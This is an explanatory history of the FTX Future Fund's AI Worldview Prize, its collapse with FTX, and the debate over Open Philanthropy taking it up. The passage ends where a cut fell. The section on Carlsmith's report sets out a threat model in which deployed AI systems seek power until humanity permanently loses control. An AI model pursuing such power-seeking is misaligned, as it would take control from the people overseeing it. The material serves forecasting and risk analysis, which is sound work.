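# How the FTX Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize Led to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, 2022–2023

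## The two funders and the AI forecasts behind their grants

Two philanthropic funders, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, ran competitions offering money for analysis that would change their minds about the future of artificial intelligence. The Future Fund, whose money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its AI Worldview Prize in September 2022, with top awards of $1.5 million. FTX collapsed within weeks, and the Prize lapsed. Open Philanthropy, an older funder with similar views, opened its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) called it the "spiritual successor" to the Prize, though it offered only $225,000 in total. Entrants in both competitions argued about the probability that human-level AI will exist by a given date and the probability that, if it does, humanity will disastrously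 lose control of it.

### The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

The Future Fund opened to the public at the end of February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the main donor, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions. In its launch announcement, the Future Fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give away $1 billion. Its four-person team consisted of chief executive Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

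The fund's four-person team had no specialist officers in any field and could not vet a billion dollars of grants in the ordinary way. It used 2022 to test ways to give away a lot of money with little staff time. Two of these were an open call for applications and "regranting", in which the fund gave budgets to outsiders who picked the grantees. A third was large prizes for finished work, an idea the team admitted it had thought through less.

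By the middle of the year, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). AI accounted for 76 of them, more than any other field, but received only $20 million, less than biological risks ($30 million) and effective altruism ($34 million). The open call had drawn over 1,700 applications and taken a great deal of staff time, and the team now preferred regranting. The fund had paid for a few prizes that other people ran, including $900,000 for a blogging prize. It had drafted plans for a large prize of its own but had not yet tested one.

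Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy says its grants since 2014 total more than $5 billion. Its AI grantees have included university researchers, OpenAI (in 2017) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

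When a reader asked at the launch what the new fund would add, a member of the Future Fund team answered that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and its worldview "very similar". The fund also copied Open Philanthropy's 10% cap on universities' overhead costs. Beckstead had come from Open Philanthropy. After he left the Future Fund, a commenter on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, wrote that he had been "in charge of longtermist grantmaking" at Open Philanthropy, meaning grants aimed at the long-run future.

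Nick Beckstead was senior in Open Philanthropy's research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. The speaker biography for *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* (2020), from his time there, says he oversaw "a substantial part" of that work. The EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* entry says "much of" it and gives his title as program officer. Neither describes him as its sole head, so calling him that seems somewhat too strong.

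### Two probabilities and a budget

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less, but the two funders worded it differently. Beckstead, who wrote the announcement of the Prize, asked readers to imagine that for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. He counted as AGI any AI that transforms the world as deeply as that would, even if people kept a few jobs. For the Contest, Schukraft and Favaloro had in mind AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly every task of economic or strategic value. Because their definition is about what the AI can do and Beckstead's is about its effect on the world, a machine that could do everything but sat unused might count as AGI for Open Philanthropy and not for the Future Fund.

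An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Neither AGI nor such a catastrophe has happened before, so the funders used subjective probabilities rather than past frequencies. A subjective probability is a degree of belief, expressed as the betting odds a person would consider fair. Someone who puts AGI by 2043 at 20% would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then.

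Beckstead's own figures in September 2022 were 20% for AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100. Given AGI by 2070, he put the chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control at 15%. He described his forecast as roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much probability on a year near the start as on one at the end of the century. A trapezoid of that shape which holds 60% in all puts close to 20% before 2043, so the figures hang together, and about 41% before 2070. The risk that would concern a funder is then

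P(AGI by 2070 and catastrophe) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(catastrophe, given AGI by 2070) ≈ 0.41 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. Cut either factor to a tenth and the answer falls to 0.6%, at which point a grantmaker might well prefer to spend on pandemics. The date also matters apart from the product. A scholarship that turns a student into a researcher in ten years does nothing about AGI that arrives in five. Beckstead thought it quite possible that the fund's interest in AI was "a misguided sideshow", or else that it ought to be far larger, and he expected the answer to move hundreds of millions of dollars.

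Open Philanthropy had reasoned the same way for years. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its work on AI risk, wrote that he saw a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He added that without that belief, AI would probably have stayed on the list of causes but would not have ranked so high. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, later brought up the passage.

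Superforecasters, a term popularized by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, are people with a strong measured record of predicting shorter-term events, which makes them a natural source of better forecasts. The Future Fund wanted a panel of them to check its own judging. Beckstead conceded that nobody had shown them to be better at predicting distant events, and he thought of them as "a lay jury".

### Three reports from Open Philanthropy

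Beckstead relied on reports Open Philanthropy's researchers had published in 2020 and 2021 for his own estimates. In her 2020 draft report, usually called "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She defined it as software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, which in practice meant raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. This is a higher bar than many people's idea of AGI.

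She first asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system, given what researchers knew in 2020. She drew six guesses, called anchors, from biology. A participant in the LessWrong discussion copied the medians below from her report.

| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Operations needed in 2020 | Operations needed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 10^26 |
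| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback quickly | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10^38 | 10^34 |
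| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10^36 |

The requirement falls over time because algorithms improve. Cotra estimated that it halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. The amount of computation somebody can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Transformative AI becomes possible in the year when the affordable amount reaches the requirement. Cotra weighted the six anchors by how plausible she found them and arrived at a median of 2050.

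The anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on their weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, thought Cotra's framework was the best anyone had produced. He changed the parameters he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. Cotra herself shortened her timelines two years after the report.

In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson asked how likely a person should think AGI is before looking at any such detail. He treated the search for AGI as a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, so each failure lowers the estimate for the next trial. He modeled this with a beta-geometric distribution. In its simplest form, if the first trial has a 1 in m chance of success, the next trial after n failures has a chance of 1 in (n + m). Suppose m is 300 and each trial is a calendar year, starting in 1956, when AI research got its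 name. After 64 failures, the chance of at least one success in the sixteen years to 2036 is 16/(64 + 299 + 16), or about 4%. Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort and by computing power, which have grown much faster than the number of years, and his central estimate was 8% by 2036.

Joe Carlsmith took up the other probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the danger into six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. By 2070:

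- it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, act and understand their situation well enough to gain real power (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build them (80%);
- building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do, while still being attractive to deploy (40%);
- some deployed systems seek power at large scale (65%);
- this grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%);
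- the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Beckstead found Carlsmith's original figures reasonable, if "perhaps somewhat low" in total. Dividing Carlsmith's 5% by the 65% for the first step gives about 8%, roughly half of Beckstead's own 15%, although Carlsmith's systems are not quite AGI. On timelines, Beckstead combined Davidson's prior with a view of hardware needs close to Cotra's. He could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but he had found no argument for such an early date convincing enough to move him far from those models.

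### The 2025 dispute over the estimates

Three years after the Prize, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this whole body of work in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He argued that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists, especially those in Oxford, had expected AGI too late and put the risk of ruin too low. He said they had reached these beliefs through invalid reasoning and let them control funding. He wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the house view, and that MIRI should expect decisions on its own funding to rest on roughly those premises.

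He dismissed Carlsmith's method as a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The complaint is that almost any claim looks unlikely if someone splits it into enough steps and gives each a modest probability, especially if they forget that the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have come true.

Yudkowsky invited people to prove him wrong by showing that people with shorter timelines and higher estimates of risk had actually steered money or publicity before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Evidence that staff could voice other opinions would not satisfy him.

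Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, responded to the part of the charge about Oxford. In 2017 he had asked colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their forecasts for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034. MacAskill added that Ord had put existential risk from AI at 10%, and admitted that his own timelines had been wrong. Ord's figures are good evidence against that part of the charge, at least on timelines, but they don't show who controlled Open Philanthropy's money.

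The most useful replies on that question came in the LessWrong thread. One participant, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, largely accepted Yudkowsky's description: around 2020 the organisation's view, if it had one, was a median about thirty years away and a 10% chance of ruin. He doubted that this had changed its technical grants much, because people who fund AI safety nearly always plan for the earlier and more dangerous scenarios, where they are more likely to make a difference. Another participant believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios, and cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement.

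Karnofsky also replied. In 2021 he had given transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060; he now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031. He conceded that his earlier timelines might count as bad, but denied that this made the grants bad. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent much of his time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He argued that a trader can make good decisions about a stock without precisely forecasting its price.

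This did little to change Yudkowsky's mind. He thought that if a funder tells applicants that AI is probably decades off and probably survivable, but that it will pay for some papers just in case, those papers will do more harm than good, because researchers know what their funder believes. By contrast, the former grantee remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to tell him their opinion, for fear that grantees would adjust their own to match. Other recollections supported Yudkowsky. One participant described a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly. Another said that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the bottom of the range because of the signal a larger grant would send.

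Karnofsky's 2016 post is stronger evidence than these memories because he wrote it at the time. In it, he ties the size of the AI programme to a 10% chance of early AGI rather than to a median forecast, which counts against the idea that a distant median held down the whole budget. The post offers little evidence on whether the house view shaped which researchers got the money, and on that question both sides relied mostly on memory.

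People also disagreed about whether the forecasts were wrong. Replying to Yudkowsky on the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had been forecasting when an economic explosion would happen, and that his own median for that was still around 2045. Cotra also didn't expect unusually slow progress by the standards of the time. According to one LessWrong participant, she projected in 2020 that training runs would cost $1 billion by 2025, whereas superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

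## The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize, September 2022

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund published Beckstead's three estimates and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) explained that they thought outsiders had not examined the fund's assumptions about AI closely enough, and that they wanted a "bold and decisive" test of prizes as a way to give money away. Earlier that year, Beckstead had told EA Forum readers that the fund might publish the background numbers it used in its grant decisions and run competitions to improve them.

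The team also wanted to test a claim critics sometimes make, that speculation about AI is foolish and experts could easily refute it if they bothered to engage. A large enough prize would give those experts a reason to do so.

### The questions and the awards

The largest awards depended on prize thresholds, the probabilities to which an entry had to move Beckstead's estimate.

| Question | Beckstead's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
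|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no award |

The fund could pay intermediate sums for intermediate changes. It would also pay $200,000 for an analysis that became the new standard reference on any of the questions, and $200,000 for the standard critique of the fund's position. Neither award required an entry to reach a threshold, so people who agreed with Beckstead could still win. He said that earlier reports by Cotra and Carlsmith would have earned the reference award.

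Below these came $50,000 each for the three entries that most informed the fund's thinking, and $15,000 each for the next three to ten. These smaller awards were the only ones the fund guaranteed. If nobody moved an estimate far enough and nothing became a standard work, it had to pay just

3 × $50,000 + 3 × $15,000 = $195,000

or about an eighth of the headline figure, and the best entrant could count on only $50,000.

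In the following weeks, Beckstead explained what the questions meant. On the EA Forum, a reader called finnhambly asked whether a narrow AI tool would count as AGI if a person used it to design a virus that wiped out humanity. Beckstead said it would not, but that he would probably count an AI that formed the plan itself and released the virus without human direction, even if it could not yet do everybody's job.

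Eli Lifland, a forecaster, asked whether a future would count as a catastrophe if it seemed wonderful by today's standards but achieved less than 1% of what humanity could have had. Beckstead said it would. He did not count a future ruined because an AI did what it was told by someone who disregarded animal suffering, since nobody would have lost control of the AI. The threshold awards also left out the danger that whoever controls advanced AI might use it to seize enormous power, though the team had described that danger in the same announcement.

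### How much evidence a threshold required

Percentages make the thresholds hard to compare, and odds are more useful. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 15% is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of new evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Going from 15% to 7% takes the odds from 0.176 to 0.075, which divides them by about 2.3. Going from 15% to 75% takes them from 0.176 to 3, which multiplies them by 17. The same calculation for every threshold gives:

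| Question and starting estimate | Lower $500,000 threshold | Upper $500,000 threshold | Lower $1.5 million threshold | Upper $1.5 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe given AGI (15%) | ÷ 2.3 | × 3.1 | ÷ 5.7 | × 17 |
| AGI by 2043 (20%) | ÷ 2.3 | × 3.3 | ÷ 8.1 | × 12 |
| AGI by 2100 (60%) | ÷ 3.5 | none | none | none |

A single good argument might change the odds by a factor of 2.3, provided Beckstead had not already taken it into account. A factor of 17 would take more than three independent arguments of that strength, all pointing in the same direction. The schedule was also more favorable to people who thought the risk was small. They could earn $1.5 million by lowering the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 5.7, while a pessimist had to raise them by a factor of 17 for the same prize.

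### Judging

Entrants had three months, until 23 December, and could submit only original work published after the announcement. The Future Fund would judge the entries itself, and its decisions would be final. It did not promise to explain them to losing entrants. It would not reward anything it thought harmful to publish, such as a concrete recipe for building AGI. Beckstead noted that his estimates did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or the fund's donors.

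Grant Fleming, a commenter, saw a problem with this last rule. He thought one of the better arguments for distant AGI was that current neural networks lack a critical component that researchers are ignoring. An entrant would have to describe that component to make the argument well, and the fund might then disqualify the entry as dangerous.

The fund did not promise to read every entry. Beckstead and colleagues expected that a big winner would first publish an argument that attracted a lot of favourable attention. People they trusted would then bring it to the fund, whose staff would study it, probably talk to the author, and change their minds. A commenter called Finngoeslong urged them to read everything, even if an intern only skimmed each piece for ten minutes, but the fund kept its policy. Finngoeslong had pointed out that about half the winners of Open Philanthropy's recent Cause Exploration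 Prizes had drawn almost no attention on the forum, and would easily have been missed if the staff had not committed to reading every entry.

The panel of superforecasters was meant to reassure people who doubted that a funder that had already put tens of millions of dollars into the field would admit a mistake. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose the members, who would judge independently. If they thought the fund had wrongly denied someone a threshold award, it would pay that person at least $200,000, with at most one such payment per question. They could also recommend extra awards at the lower levels. But they would look only at entries that readers had upvoted or nominated, so both sets of judges could miss a good entry that no reader had noticed. The philosopher David Thorstad suggested adding a judge who was less worried about AI than most effective altruists.

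The original rules seem to have required entrants to post on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Leon Lang objected that some people would not want to associate themselves publicly with those communities. Geoffrey Miller defended the requirement, arguing that votes and comments would help judges sort through hundreds of entries. Guy Raveh replied that experts on those forums mostly shared the fund's views already, or were more pessimistic. The final rules let people publish anywhere and submit a form, so the fund appears to have given way.

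### Objections from readers

The fund had reserved the right to change the rules until 7 October. The day after the announcement, Beckstead asked readers to imagine that the Prize had failed to change the fund's mind and to say what would have made it succeed.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had started writing a case that the risk was high but got stuck because he did not know Beckstead's cruxes, the beliefs his conclusions depended on. Beckstead had probably read the same arguments, so Habryka thought some other belief must explain their disagreement, but he could not guess which. Beckstead referred him to Carlsmith's six steps and said it would help to know which of those probabilities were wrong. This gave entrants specific probabilities to challenge, and persuading Beckstead to halve any one of them would bring his estimate almost to the 7% threshold. However, Beckstead's estimate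 was higher than Carlsmith's original estimate, and he did not say which steps he would raise.

Yonatan Cale, who put the chance of doom at around 80%, worried that if entrants attacked arguments Beckstead did not hold, the fund might conclude that even offering $1.5 million had turned up no flaws in its views. Cale offered $100 of his own money to anyone who could persuade him of something like the fund's estimates.

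Raveh thought it odd to spend so much on changing one person's views when the fund could reward work that would persuade many people. He asked whether Beckstead personally controlled all the fund's money, and got no answer in the thread. The team had explained in the announcement that it focused on its own probabilities because it wanted to learn as much as possible. That is a reasonable aim for a funder, but the defence is weaker if only one member of the team has stated a probability.

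Linch, another commenter, thought three months was too short and suggested six months or a year, but the deadline did not change. He argued that people have jobs and need time to form a coherent view of such a large subject, and that the deadline suited those who already had a counterargument or a draft. He doubted anyone would discover the best counterarguments by Christmas if they did not exist yet. Peter Wildeford proposed that the fund commit to running the competition again if nobody won the largest prizes.

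Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, disliked the all-or-nothing thresholds. Two entries might each move Beckstead halfway to a threshold, and neither would win. An entrant with evidence on both sides would also have a better chance of winning by presenting only the evidence that pushed towards a threshold. Sempere wanted the fund to pay in proportion to how far each entry moved its beliefs.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in effective altruism, replied that small changes in probability are worth much less to a funder than proportional payment implies. Suppose a funder is unsure whether AGI will come early or late and splits its money equally between projects for each case. If its probability of early AGI rises from 50% to 51%, it moves 1% of its budget, and that money does only slightly more good. If the probability rises to 60%, it moves ten times as much money, and each dollar moved does roughly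 ten times as much additional good. Assuming logarithmic returns, the larger change is therefore worth about a hundred times as much as the smaller one.

Sempere accepted that big changes in the fund's views might be far more valuable, but thought it should still reward information, because paying people to change its mind invites distortions. Both points seem right. The rules partly addressed this problem, since the fund could split an award between entries that together reached a threshold, and the $50,000 awards had no threshold. They did little to discourage one-sided advocacy. Jay Bailey, who was thinking of entering, planned to work out his own probabilities before looking at the contest because he feared the money would bias him.

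Michael Dickens praised the Prize but pointed out a gap. The team had said it might be "focusing on entirely different aspects of the problem", yet an entrant who proved this, or who showed that another cause mattered more, would not have reached any of the thresholds. He also thought it would be much easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of making AI safe by a factor of ten than to lower its estimate of the risk from 15% to 1.5%, although both would have the same effect on how much good its money could do. A commenter called weeatquince added other arguments that seemed out of scope, including the claim that long-range predictions deserve little weight in decisions. Beckstead replied to Dickens that the Prize was an experiment and that the fund had begun with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly. An entry of the kind Dickens described might still have won $50,000,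 but not the larger prizes.

The most detailed objection came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, who asked why an expert would spend weeks on a critique without knowing why earlier ones had failed to change minds. Open Philanthropy had already paid outside experts to review the reports on which Beckstead relied, and their criticism had apparently changed little. After considering the reviews, Karnofsky had written that he believed his overall thesis more strongly than before. In nostalgebraist's judgment, all three reviews of Davidson's report on prior probabilities were strongly negative. One reviewer, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure for this kind of uncertainty. Three academic economists reviewed the final version of Davidson's separate report on explosive economic growth. Two thought such growth very unlikely, and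 one of them, Dietrich Vollrath, put it at "Like 0%".

Davidson replied that he had published a response to every review and that nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound harsher than they were. Halpern had called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, and the reviewers mostly objected to its precision rather than arguing that its answer was too high or too low. Davidson's correction is fair, but it also shows a weakness in the Prize, because a critic who believes nobody should put a single number on AGI could not easily move Beckstead's number to a threshold. Such a critic could still have tried for the $200,000 critique award, but would have had to persuade the same judges.

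### AGI forecasts since 2022

Several commenters thought Beckstead's dates were too late, and many forecasters have since moved in their direction. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff, and outperform the best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, which Beckstead's estimates did not assume. The update also forecast what AI will be able to do, whereas Beckstead required it to transform the world. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a panel in April and May. The median expert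 gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a median date of 2050. Multiplying the first two figures gives roughly 20% by 2039, four years earlier than Beckstead's 20%. The survey's definition covered only non-physical work and allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had.

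## The collapse of FTX and Open Philanthropy's decision to step in, November 2022

The Prize had been open for less than six weeks when FTX, the company behind it, began to fail. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on the finances of Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. About 40% of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets were in FTT, a token that FTX had issued, so that holding would lose most of its value if people stopped trusting FTX.

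Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that it would sell its holdings of FTT, worth about $529 million. The token's price fell, and customers withdrew about $6 billion from FTX, which soon could not meet further withdrawals. On 8 November Binance made a non-binding agreement to buy FTX, but it backed out a day later, citing reports that FTX had mishandled customers' money. FTX had lent a large part of its customers' deposits to Alameda, and its accounts were about $8 billion short. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 100 affiliates filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Ellison, Wang and Singh, the colleagues who had also given money to the Future Fund, pleaded guilty.

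The fund had no endowment, so the Prize could pay out only for as long as FTX could. Bankman-Fried had told the *New York Times* in October that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", because he did not have enough ready money to set up an endowment. Greg Colbourn, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, asked the fund's former staff why they had not insisted on money that FTX could not access.

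### The resignation and the end of the Prize

The fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, as Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The team posted its open letter on the EA Forum at 02:04 on 11 November, when it was still the evening of the 10th in the United States, which is probably why some accounts give the later date.

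Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they were leaving because they could no longer do their work or process grants, and because they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had been funding their work. They thought the fund would probably break many of its grant commitments, which had totaled $160 million by September. Ramakrishnan, MacAskill and Avital Balwit also signed the statement.

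Some readers thought the Future Fund's staff had left too soon. Alex Catalán Flores asked why they had not worked out their notice, since they could have helped grantees more if they had kept access to the fund's documents and emails. Their departure left nobody to judge the Prize six weeks before its deadline.

The letter did not mention the Prize. The next morning a reader called Remmelt asked, under both the letter and the original announcement, whether anyone would still evaluate the entries. Beckstead eventually added a note at the top of the announcement, written "purely in a personal capacity". He told entrants that it now seemed "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out", and that he was very sad about the disruption. The note is undated, but it mentions the bankruptcy, so he wrote it on 11 November or later. He also advised people to save their work for Open Philanthropy's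 contest, which he can't have done before 21 November.

Beckstead no longer had any authority over the Prize, so his statement was a prediction rather than a formal cancellation. The rules had allowed the fund to change or discontinue the awards after 23 December, but by then it had no staff, and nobody else appears to have announced a cancellation on its behalf. The Prize lapsed, and there is no sign that the fund paid any award, including the $195,000 it had guaranteed.

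Entrants had a weaker claim on the fund than its grantees, who had at least been promised particular sums. Beckstead and colleagues had left every award to the fund's discretion, and the contest terms said that FTX's philanthropic arm would not be liable for any damages connected with the contest. But some grantees, unlike entrants, worried about having to return money. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers had lost money the fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay their grants before they could be ordered to.

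### The entrants

Before the end of the month, a writer named Jordan asked in an EA Forum post, *Will AI Worldview Prize funding be replaced*, how likely another funder was to step in. Jordan had spent a couple of weeks working through the arguments about AI risk from first principles and had planned to spend five more on research and writing, but whether that still made sense depended on the answer. One reader responded by setting up a prediction market on the question.

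Another, who had also put a good deal of time into a draft, proposed that a new funder offer $250,000 for the best essay, $150,000 for the second, $100,000 for the third and $50,000 each for about ten honourable mentions:

$250,000 + $150,000 + $100,000 + 10 × $50,000 = $1 million

This reader had always thought the $1.5 million awards were unlikely to be paid, because they required such a large change of mind, and believed the smaller awards had been the realistic incentive. A fixed schedule would also make the new funder's costs predictable. The proposal would have guaranteed entrants about five times as much as the Future Fund had.

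Other people had already published. The essays that LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* tag page lists include:

- *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, by the pseudonymous writer porby;
- *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power*, in which Jacob Cannell also argued for earlier dates;
- *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by Katja Grace;
- *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, by Steven Byrnes;
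- an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that AI would transform the world but not seize control of it through "3-dimensional chess".

The fund had told entrants to use this tag, but the tag doesn't prove that an author entered. Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* also has it, but was published about a year after the others, too late for the Prize. Better evidence comes from authors who described their own work as an entry. Porby did so in a later comment, and at least three essays on the EA Forum, including *AI predictions*, have "Future Fund AI Worldview Prize submission" in their titles.

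The essays drew uneven attention. Grace's and porby's each have more than 300 points on LessWrong, while seven of the fifteen essays at the top of the tag page have fewer than ten. The Future Fund had planned to focus on work that other people noticed and praised, so it might never have read many of the entries even if FTX had survived.

### The argument over a rescue

Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate to take over, but it had much larger problems to deal with. A few hours before the resignation letter appeared, Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that none of the money Open Philanthropy directed was exposed to FTX. However, he expected many more projects to need funding, and Open Philanthropy's own available capital had fallen over the past year. It would have to turn down some projects it would once have supported. It paused most new commitments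 on AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism for about a month while it decided how strict its funding standard should be. It would honour its existing commitments and consider Future Fund grantees in its fields alongside other applicants. It also invited applications from those the collapse had affected. A reader, Jakob, urged it to spend more than usual for a year, because people it trusted had already vetted these projects. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had probably applied a lower standard because more money was available at the time.

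On 11 November Colbourn asked Open Philanthropy to see the Prize through, perhaps with smaller awards. He argued that the answers were critical to how effective altruists divided their money between causes. He thought the largest funders badly underestimated the danger, and wanted someone to persuade them that the chance of catastrophe, if AGI were developed, was well above 35%. He also thought the answers would be very valuable even to people who disagreed with him.

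A commenter called Geuss asked why the Prize deserved better treatment than the fund's other obligations, when many projects of equal or greater merit had also lost money they were counting on. Geuss thought any remaining assets should be shared openly and fairly across everything the fund owed.

Another commenter, Jason, suggested that cancelling a grant for work that has not begun is unfair to the grantee, but that refusing to pay for finished work is worse and also makes people less willing to trust such offers in future. He admitted that it was "murky" how this applied to a prize, since most entrants would have received nothing anyway. If a hundred people had entered, the guaranteed awards would have averaged $1,950 each. Still, unless the Prize had produced no extra work, some people had done work because of it and would now go unpaid. He thought a funder might recognise this without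 paying the full awards.

Porby's experience supports Jason's premise. Porby had a part-time grant for AI safety research and still did all of that work, so the week he spent on his entry came out of his other time. He thought it extremely unlikely that he would have written the essay without a financial incentive. One person's account can't show how common this was, but at least one widely read essay would probably not have existed without the Prize.

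Guy Raveh had objected in September to spending so much on changing one person's mind. His case was stronger now that Beckstead had left, because the fund had designed the Prize around Beckstead's probabilities. It was unclear why changing them was still critical.

Colbourn answered that most leading grantmakers in effective altruism held roughly the same views as Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked how rough the comparison was. Colbourn said he meant perhaps a majority of the five who controlled the most money, and that they all believed catastrophe would not happen by default. Bensinger doubted that these grantmakers generally put the risk as low as Carlsmith had in his report. He guessed that the Future Fund's staff had been "a lot more AI-risk-skeptical" than the people at Open Philanthropy who worked on the long-run future. Colbourn had assumed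 that the two groups were about equally sceptical, but granted that Karnofsky and Cotra seemed to have become more worried recently.

Bensinger also cited a survey from the year before, in which he had asked people how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The four Open Philanthropy staff who responded answered 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Beckstead's estimate for a similar question was 15%, assuming AGI by 2070, which Bensinger's question did not assume. Three of the four were therefore already at or above 35%, the level to which an entrant would have had to move Beckstead to win $500,000. Bensinger gave Cotra's median for AGI as 18 years away, or about 2040, which implies more than a 50% chance by 2043. Beckstead's figure for 2043 was 20%, and the upper prize threshold was 45%.

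As Bensinger acknowledged, four people are too few to establish what Open Philanthropy as a whole believed. But their answers show that Beckstead's numbers did not represent everyone's. An essay that would have astonished him might have contained nothing new for some of Open Philanthropy's staff, and the one who answered 6% would have needed a different argument from the two who answered 50%. This weakens the case for continuing the Prize with its original thresholds. It barely weakens the case for another competition, because a funder whose own staff gave answers ranging from 6% to 50% still has a lot to learn.

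An anonymous commenter thought the attention to one man's beliefs was a distraction. The commenter believed the Prize was meant to inform everyone in effective altruism, but thought that spending that much money on it at that point would probably be a mistake.

### The pre-announcement of 21 November

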